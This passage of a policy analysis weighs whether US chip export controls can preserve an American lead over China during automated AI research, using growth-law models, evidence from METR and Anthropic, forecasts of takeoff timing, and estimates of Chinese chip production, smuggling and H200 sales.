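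The answer matters less for the chip controls, however, because research effort is proportional to compute either way. Ho and Whitfill also consider a case in which experimental compute counts for about two thirds of research effort and labour for one third. This cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1, so there is no explosion. Effort changes from C·A to C^(2/3) · (C·A)^(1/3), which simplifies to C · A^(1/3). The growth law therefore keeps its factor of C^λ, and a follower with *k* times less compute still takes k^λ times as long.

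If experiments need too many chips for an intelligence explosion to happen, that is a reason to expect slower progress, but not a reason to expect a shorter delay for the side with fewer chips. If anything, such a bottleneck strengthens the link between compute and the lead, because clever researchers can't make up for missing hardware. Slower progress does weaken the critical-window argument, though, because the capability gap grows more slowly and China has more time to build its own chips before the gap is decisive.

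Bottlenecks other than compute shrink the lead. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from better training data. If so, a follower with fewer chips but good data could keep up better than the growth law implies, and it could get some of that data from the leader's models. Training runs that take a fixed three months would also delay both sides equally. The growth law applies only to the part of the work that more chips can speed up.

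### Leaks and unequal starts

The follower can learn from the leader by distilling its models, stealing their weights or reading published research. If everything the leader learns reaches the follower after *L* months, the follower will never be much more than *L* months behind, however few chips it has.

With λ at 0.5 and a compute gap of 6 to 1, the lead grows by 1.45 months each month. If *L* is six months, the lead reaches six months early in the fifth month and then stops growing. With a gap of 12 to 1, it reaches six months in the third month and also stops there. Once the lead reaches *L*, tighter chip controls don't increase the software lead, although the follower still has fewer chips to run whatever it has copied.

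A lead capped at a fixed number of months can still be a large lead in capability if progress is explosive. In the earlier explosive case, a follower that gets the leader's software six months late is at level 16 in month 18, while the leader is at 256. In the slowing case, the leader is only at 39 in that month. Security and chip controls therefore support each other most when progress is fast, and a government that expects slow progress has less to gain from both.

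*L* is different for each kind of leak. Distillation depends on access to the leader's outputs, so a company can delay it by keeping its best model for internal research. Distillation also copies what a model can do without revealing how the company trained it. Stealing the weights gives a more complete copy, but the thief has to steal again when the leader trains a better model. Companies could also stop publishing their methods altogether if they decided the methods were too valuable to share.

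Recent experience suggests *L* could be short. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. The best open models are Chinese, and their makers have much less compute than the American leaders. Leaks explain only part of this small gap. Chinese companies also do good research of their own, and people still did much of the work on both sides.

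Some leaked ideas may be useless to a company without enough chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. They give an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If the leader has 6 units of compute and algorithms of quality 6, its capability is 36. A follower that steals those algorithms but has only 1 unit of compute has a capability of 1. Under the usual assumption that capability is algorithm quality multiplied by compute, the follower would have 6. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two, so the follower's lack of compute would protect the leader even after a theft.

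The rivals may also start with different software, and small initial differences matter more when compute is scarce, because the follower takes longer than the leader to make the same progress. If the follower starts behind by an amount that would take the leader four months of automated research, it needs almost ten months to make up the difference with a sixth of the leader's compute. It then reaches the leader's twelve-month level after 39 months instead of 29. If it starts ahead by the same amount, perhaps because it has learned to use scarce chips well, it needs only about 20 months. If its models cannot yet do research when the leader's can, it also begins automated research later.

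### Software, chip technology and chip production

Everything so far concerns software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI improves AI software. In the second, it designs chips that each do more computing. In the third, it helps make more chips by building and running factories, power plants and the robots that work in them. In their terms, a software intelligence explosion needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion uses the first two, and a full-stack explosion uses all three.

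The software loop is the fastest because a company can run a better model on the chips it already owns almost as soon as training ends. New chips must first be designed and manufactured, and factories take years to build. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on software.

A software-only explosion would favour whoever has the most chips when it begins, because neither side would have time to build many more. *C* would therefore be close to constant, as the growth law assumes. Davidson and colleagues expect such an explosion to concentrate power in one country or company by default. America has the larger stock of chips, and the controls would help it most in this case, provided that they had already limited China's stock.

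A chip-technology explosion would give more influence to the companies that design chips and make chipmaking tools, nearly all of which are in the United States or friendly countries. China would be at a disadvantage here too, and export controls on the tools would matter more than limits on finished chips.

Chip production might suit China better, because it has the world's largest manufacturing sector and a fast-growing power supply. If America had six times as much compute as China, but China's stock of chips doubled every 12 months and America's every 18, China would catch up in just under eight years. If AI sped up chip production so that both stocks doubled four times as fast, China would catch up in less than two years. No one has forecast these growth rates, but they show how a large lead in installed chips could disappear quickly if production accelerated sharply.

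China would first need the machines that print the finest circuits, which it still lacks. An industrial explosion might therefore begin in Taiwan or South Korea while China waited for those machines. China's size would matter once it had its own, or if electricity and construction became scarcer than advanced machinery.

Money adds a slower feedback loop to all three. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better models bring in revenue, which companies use to buy more compute. Without the controls, a successful Chinese company could do this as easily as an American one. The controls prevent it from spending its revenue on the best chips, so it would have to put more of that money into Chinese suppliers.

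The order of the explosions could determine whether the early advantage lasts. If the software explosion comes first and produces large gains, the leader could use its better models to design chips and run factories, and might overcome China's industrial advantages before they take effect. If software progress soon levels off, the follower reaches roughly the same level a year or two later, and the competition then depends on manufacturing.

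## How near is automated AI research, and how fast would progress then be?

The growth law describes progress after AI models take over research, but it does not predict when that happens. How explosive the growth is depends on quantities that researchers can estimate only roughly. A good deal of evidence on both questions appeared in 2026, much of it from inside Anthropic.

Tests of today's models help estimate when AI research will be automated, but they are a poor guide to how fast progress would then be. People still do an essential part of the work, and that part slows the rest.

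### What AI models already do in research

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, calculated from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. That assumes each line is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

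Anthropic also tests research skills directly by giving each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asking for a faster version that still gives correct results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would not speed up nearly as much, but the comparison between models is fair.

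A longer project addressed the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

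The evidence is weakest on judgement, which includes knowing which experiments are worth running. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers made a poor choice that led to a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answer with what the researcher did. It judged Mythos Preview's answer better in 64 percent of cases, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' answers better only about 20 percent of the time, so a model that often improves on researchers' mistakes could still be a poor replacement for them.

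Anthropic answers that great judgement may matter less than people think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), however, METR found in the autumn that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

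### How much faster is AI progress now?

Another approach is to check whether AI models are improving faster than before, and then estimate how much of the change is due to AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His company, Anthropic, had been more guarded a month earlier. Its public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

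METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, this index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

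METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and a smaller share of the speed-up in late 2025. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, uses this figure.

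The estimate leaves out a lot. The models are close to the top score on many of the benchmarks, which consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without Claude, so the 80 percent is a judgement. Outsiders cannot check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

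Public data show less sign of acceleration. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Epoch AI's benchmarking had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the difference to unreleased models. He writes that the newer internal models make it hard to maintain that the trend is unchanged apart from a single jump with Mythos, though someone who looks only at released models could see it that way.

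Revenue is an independent but ambiguous check. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so much of the increase in the combined growth rate came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total.

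If progress really has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. AI progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If software accounted for a share *q* of past progress and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires software to improve 1 + 1/*q* times as fast. That is three times as fast if *q* is a half, and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
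2. Better software takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase between four and nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the required increase is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from their internal models, which is close to Cotra's answer. But the second step is sensitive to the assumed weights of labour and experiments. If labour counted for two thirds of research effort and experiments for one third, a threefold gain in software would need only about five times the labour.

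### The claim that scaling had hit a wall

Mark MacCarthy argued at Brookings in February 2026, before these measurements, that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", and he expected future progress to come from useful applications of existing models. He was answering a question from Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who had written that the right chip policy depends on whether AI accelerates toward superintelligence or levels off for a long time.

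AI kept improving. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and within weeks it had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic. METR found that it could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, about the longest METR could measure. Even METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, implies that progress was slightly faster than before. Epoch AI found no recent speed-up, but that still means steady improvement. Epoch AI had also found a clear acceleration on several measures beginning with the reasoning models of 2024, so there was no earlier slowdown to extrapolate from.

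A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. If faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration, better methods probably do. But finding those methods also takes compute, so this does little to support the view that chips have become less important.

### When could AI take over AI research?

Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. By November all the forecasters in the group's update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that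 AI would be better than top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues based their 2027 estimate on several methods. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and a later date if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

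The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic. METR's assessment was also the biggest single reason the forecast changed. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. A surprise that large is a good reason to revise the forecast, but the revision rests largely on one uncertain number and could be reversed.

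*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had already explained why an older method was unsatisfactory. That method relied on a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. Anthropic reports that this horizon now doubles about every four months, while IFP gives a doubling time of seven months. Nobody knows how long the horizon must be before AI can do all of a company's coding, or whether any finite length is enough.

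IFP's review is more cautious. It finds support for the claim that AI companies are moving quickly toward automated research, and notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. It also cites a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human ones | 2027 |
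| Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, cited by IFP | Full automation of AI research | By 2028 |
| METR's simple model, cited by IFP | More than 99 percent of AI research tasks | By 2032 |

Past forecasts offer some guidance on whom to trust. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in such contests) expected AI to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. AI models did it in July 2025. METR's findings also surprised people who follow AI closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

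The most aggressive forecasters, by contrast, have predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. If the November forecast is too fast by the same proportion, a Superhuman AI Researcher expected in September 2027 would arrive around the start of 2028. Success at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting when AI can replace a research staff. Still, the errors in both directions are some reason to distrust very late dates and to add a few months to the earliest ones.

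### How fast would progress be afterwards?

People were still directing the research when METR measured the speed-up, so the measurement is not an estimate of takeoff speed. Cotra extrapolates from it that superintelligence could arrive within a year if each improvement in AI speeds up the next, but calls this result naive. A simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought also gives about a year, but it assumes that AI software can drive an intelligence explosion without more chips. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year and a half.

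Others reached similar conclusions after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks very rapid progress could begin soon, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

IFP says full automation might only keep progress at its current rate. As ideas get harder to find, research needs more and more labour to maintain the same pace, and AI might supply just enough. Cotra's third step relies on the same effect, which means AI's contribution must keep growing just to keep progress at twice its old rate. IFP adds that good training data could run short, and that skills learned on problems with checkable answers might not transfer to messier work.

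Any part of the job that stays slow also limits the total speedup. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating 90 percent of the work therefore makes the job at most ten times as fast, and automating 99 percent at most a hundred times. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Full automation would remove that delay but not the wait for training runs to finish. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR looked at.

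In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work and are rightly careful where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that more AI research produces proportionally more progress. The argument about slow adoption applies less inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research immediately. It applies much more to armies and factories, which have to turn a lead in software into something useful. Anthropic accepts that recursive self-improvement would not immediately change industrial production.

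### Dates and windows still open

The next table uses these forecasts, and rough guesses where nobody has published a forecast. The window begins when AI takes over AI research and ends when a lead in compute has had most of its effect.

| Reading of the evidence | AI takes over AI research | Length of window | Window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2027 | About 1 year | 2028 |
| Middle | 2028 to 2030 | 1.5 to 3 years | 2029 to 2033 |
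| Slow | 2032 or later | 5 years or more | 2037 or later |

The fast row follows the AI Futures Project and Cotra. The middle row uses the company leaders' date, allows a couple of years for delay, and takes its shortest window from the slower version of *AI 2027*. The slow row starts from METR's simple model and assumes that automation only keeps progress at its present rate, so its five-year figure is little more than a guess. Much later dates remain possible, but now only if the recent acceleration fades or judgement proves much harder to automate than coding.

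A high speed-up today brings automation closer and makes fast growth afterwards more likely, so early automation tends to come with a short window. But METR's measurements don't rule out automation in 2027 followed by years of fairly ordinary progress, with the window still open in the early 2030s.

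## Can the controls hold the compute gap open for long enough?

If AI takes over AI research in 2027, the controls need to keep China short of compute for only another year or two. If that happens in the 2030s, they need to work even after China has had years to build its own chip industry. The compute gap at either date depends on how many chips China can make and how many American chips it can still get.

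### Rhodium Group's two paths

In December 2026 Rhodium Group projected the compute gap under two American policies. In the first, Trump bargains with Beijing, and Chinese firms may rent American AI compute only through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on rented compute, crack down on smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 exports. Rhodium modelled each policy with a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production.

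Rhodium compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, wherever it is. An American company's data centre in Norway therefore counts toward neither total unless a Chinese firm rents from it. The measure also includes chips bought in earlier years, so it changes more slowly than annual production.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese output | 2030, strong Chinese output |
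|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Robust enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The compute gap starts at about 6 to 1. Under the looser policy, it peaks in 2027 and then shrinks, even if China's factories produce less than expected. Enforcement doubles the gap by 2027, and after that its size depends almost entirely on Chinese output. Rhodium expects a result between these two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology figures in the White House will probably keep Washington from committing to either policy.

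Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, which is close to Rhodium's estimate. The AI Futures Project's shares for 2024 gave a ratio of 5 to 1. These sources count compute differently, but if they are roughly comparable, the gap has widened only a little in two years of controls and record American spending.

### If the controls cause substitution

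Critics say that tight controls push China to make more chips. Rhodium varied Chinese output separately from American policy, so its figures can be recombined to test this objection. If the controls caused the entire difference between weak and strong output, tight controls would lead to the strong expansion and loose controls to the weak one.

Both paths then end at 5 to 1 in 2030, but in 2027 the gap is 12 to 1 with tight controls and only 7 to 1 with loose ones. The critical-window argument depends on this pattern, in which tight controls widen the gap early and their drawbacks come later. A government that expects the window to open in 2027 and close by 2030 should therefore prefer tight controls, even if it accepts all of the critics' claims about substitution.

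The drawback of tight controls appears after 2030, because by then the gap is closing much faster than it would under loose ones. If both trends continued, the gap in 2033 would be about 2 to 1 with tight controls and 3.6 to 1 with loose ones. China would reach parity around 2035 under tight controls and in the mid-2040s under loose ones. This extrapolation is too long to take literally, but it shows the risk. If the window opens after 2030, and tight controls do cause this much substitution, they leave America worse off when compute matters most.

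The growth law from the earlier discussion of leads can convert these gaps into months of lead. The next table assumes that automated research starts in 2027 from equal software, that the leader needs 12 months to reach some important level, that λ is 0.5, and that the American stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year. It also assumes that the gap changes smoothly from its 2027 value to its 2030 value.

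| Policy | Lead with weak Chinese output | Lead with strong Chinese output |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, transactional | 10 months | 9 months |
| Robust enforcement | 16 months | 12 months |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese output, enforcement adds about six months to the lead in the weak case and three months in the strong case. If the controls cause all of the substitution, enforcement adds only about two months, because the follower's stock of chips grows quickly while it catches up. If the window opens in 2033, the same method gives a lead of about three months with tight controls and six months with loose ones.

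Two months is a good deal less than supporters usually have in mind, though it could still matter in an explosive takeoff.

Even a wide gap only delays China's access to any particular capability. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a country with a twelfth of the compute could train the same model after about 21 months, and one with a seventh could do so after about 17. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, uses an economic model for the research organisation RAND to argue that more actors find a capability worth acquiring as it gets cheaper to reproduce. Export controls therefore delay its spread for only a limited time, and their effect can weaken even if the rules never change.

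### How many chips can China make?

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, is much further behind Nvidia than China is behind America in total compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million, a ratio of roughly 25 to 1 in Nvidia's favor. Even at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output would be no more than 6 percent of Nvidia's.

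American forecasters have underestimated how many AI chips China would make. In 2025 the Commerce Department said Huawei could make only 200,000 that year, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) used a deliberately high assumption of 800,000, double the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. But even assuming that Huawei's output would more than double in 2026 and double again in 2027, CFR calculated that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The 2026 figure has held up well, because Nvidia has kept improving its chips.

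Much of Huawei's recent output also relies on foreign parts rather than Chinese substitutes. Its best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through a shell company, and memory from South Korea.

#### Memory

Memory is now the tightest limit. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, about 510,000 rely on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

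If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its compute output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2028 it would make about a million H100 equivalents, against nearly a hundred million for Nvidia. Measured by memory bandwidth, which limits some kinds of work more than arithmetic does, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

The memory shortage should ease as CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, expands. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia also gets more computing out of each gigabyte, and that advantage grows from 2.7-fold to about ninefold. Multiplying the two advantages gives a compute gap of nearly 200 to 1 in 2026 and about 100 to 1 in 2028, counting only the Huawei chips that Chinese memory can support.

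Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, a consultancy report, also identifies memory as the bottleneck, but its forecast for China is far more optimistic. It predicts that Chinese firms will stop depending on foreign suppliers for the most advanced HBM by 2028 and for AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI's projections already include a tenfold or greater expansion of Chinese HBM by 2030, so the two forecasts differ mostly on the quality of the chips that will use that memory.

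#### Processors and lithography

SMIC, China's leading foundry, could make tens of millions of processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that capacity at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The firm called these estimates conservative, and Huawei is also building its own factories.

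McGuire calculates that Huawei would need about 200 million of its best chips to match Nvidia in 2027. Even under generous assumptions about defects, making them would take 11 million wafers, but 80,000 wafers a month is less than one million a year.

SMIC cannot easily improve the chips themselves because it has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. It has to print each fine pattern in several passes with older machines, which is slow and produces more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at this disadvantage through 2030 and Chinese-made advanced lithography machines to arrive only after that. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the best-known Chinese toolmaker in this field, was founded in 2002 and had not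 produced even the previous generation of machine by 2025.

Huawei is trying to get around the problem by stacking one layer of processor on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It already does this in phone chips, but defects make it much harder for big AI chips. If 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same density of defects leaves only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips working. A stack needs two good layers, so about half of the small stacks and about 1 percent of the large ones would work, before counting bonding failures. Huawei plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser layers in 2028.

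The tool controls leave much of this route open because they do not cover most of the machines that bond two layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, the Dutch company that leads one part of that market, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China produces 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. This isn't directly comparable with a national compute gap, because other Chinese designers would add to Huawei's output and Nvidia sells to the whole world. But it suggests that Rhodium's strong expansion, which narrows the gap to 5 to 1 despite tight controls, would be a remarkable achievement, so the substitution test above was a harsh one.

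### American chips in Chinese hands

The gap in compute can be 6-to-1 while the gap in production is 25-to-1, mainly because Chinese firms use so many American chips. Over the next year or two, Washington can change the compute gap more by limiting Chinese firms' access to those chips than by slowing Huawei.

Renting abroad was the largest legal source. Chinese companies got up to a quarter of their computing power from Nvidia chips in other countries, especially Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). If they lost that full quarter, the gap would widen from 6:1 to 8:1. For the gap to reach Rhodium's 12:1, China's remaining compute would have to fall by another third relative to America's, through less smuggling, fewer H200s or slower growth.

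The November rule on rentals had effects within weeks. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put related loans on hold. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

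Smuggling is much bigger than many people assumed. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They infer a flow worth at least $11 billion in 2026 from public trade statistics alone. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Smuggling doesn't explain all of that gap, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per server are far too high for ordinary servers.

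Amodei had expected smuggling to become much harder at around $10 billion. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026) puts the value of the restricted chips now held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. Jensen Huang told Congress on 1 December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

$11 billion would buy 275,000 current Nvidia chips at about $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes. Nvidia's average chip in 2026 has about as much compute as four H100s, so the purchase would amount to 1.1 million H100 equivalents, more than Huawei's output for the year. Even if half the money went to mark-ups and other server parts, smuggling would still supply more than half as much compute as Huawei.

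#### Licensed sales

H200 exports could matter as much. IFP estimated that the January 2026 rule could allow up to a million chips, about four times the compute China could manufacture itself that year. An H200 does about the same arithmetic as an H100, so this implies that China would make only around 250,000 H100 equivalents, and a million H200s would multiply its new supply by five. With Epoch AI's higher figure for Huawei, they would roughly double it. In either case, the chips would help Chinese firms where they are weakest, in compute for training frontier models. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that the sales would help the firms make up this shortage in the short term.

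Allowing exports of better chips would narrow the gap even more. IFP calculated that exports of the B30A, a cut-down version of a newer Nvidia chip, would shrink the American compute advantage to less than 4 to 1. In its most aggressive scenario, where every American chip company sells comparable chips to China, China would end up slightly ahead, at 1.1 to 1.

That case requires a lot of Chinese investment. Brookings notes that limited capital and the controls both hold back Chinese AI companies. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned $650 billion in capital spending in a single year. Some of the compute gap would therefore remain even if Washington dropped every restriction.

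All of these ratios depend on China's total compute, which outsiders can only estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese AI services need about 237,000 H100 equivalents running continuously. At normal rates of use, that requires at least 431,000 installed, and training requires about 128,000 more. The total of 559,000 is a minimum, and it is smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026 alone. If China had half as much compute as Rhodium assumes, the gap would already be 12 to 1. But the closeness of Chinese models to American ones would then be even harder to attribute to chips.

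### Huang's case for selling

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned, following what it called input from senior levels of the government. He remains the best-known opponent of tight controls. He argues that they speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American ones, a dependence that could give Washington influence later.

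Software is probably the best evidence for his view. Nvidia's chips are easy to use partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding problems with its programming tools, which Nvidia then fixes. Huawei's tools are far less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI points out that the controls push more Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, which gives Huawei the bug reports and design advice it needs to improve. A Chinese company that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have little reason to help Huawei.

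Supporters reply that Beijing decided on self-reliance long before the controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for using more domestic chips. Huawei designed an AI chip in 2019 that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, according to McGuire. The company lost access to TSMC's factories soon afterwards and made no more AI chips until 2024, when it released a substantially worse one.

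This history is only a partial answer to Huang. China wanted to design its own chips anyway, but Huawei was happy to have TSMC manufacture them until Washington stopped it. The controls seem to have made it urgent to manufacture them in China as well. They also set Huawei back about four years.

Beijing's current policy is stronger evidence for the reply. Beijing has told Chinese chip factories to buy half of their tools from domestic suppliers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. Officials have reportedly told AI companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips, while considering whether to let them have H200s for advanced research. Rationing foreign chips this way would let Beijing cover its immediate shortage and still guarantee Huawei a market.

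IFP adds that Huawei cannot meet existing demand. While a memory shortage limits Huawei's production, each Nvidia chip sold in China adds to the country's compute without taking a customer from Huawei. That argument should hold until about 2028. If Chinese memory then becomes plentiful, Huawei will need buyers for many more chips, and American competition could slow it down. The case for selling chips to hinder substitution therefore gets stronger with time.

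Chinese dependence on American chips gives Washington influence only if it can threaten to cut off supply, and that threat is weaker because chips already sold keep working. IFP finds that earlier generations were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. A Chinese company that bought H200s in 2026 could therefore keep using them throughout an early critical window.

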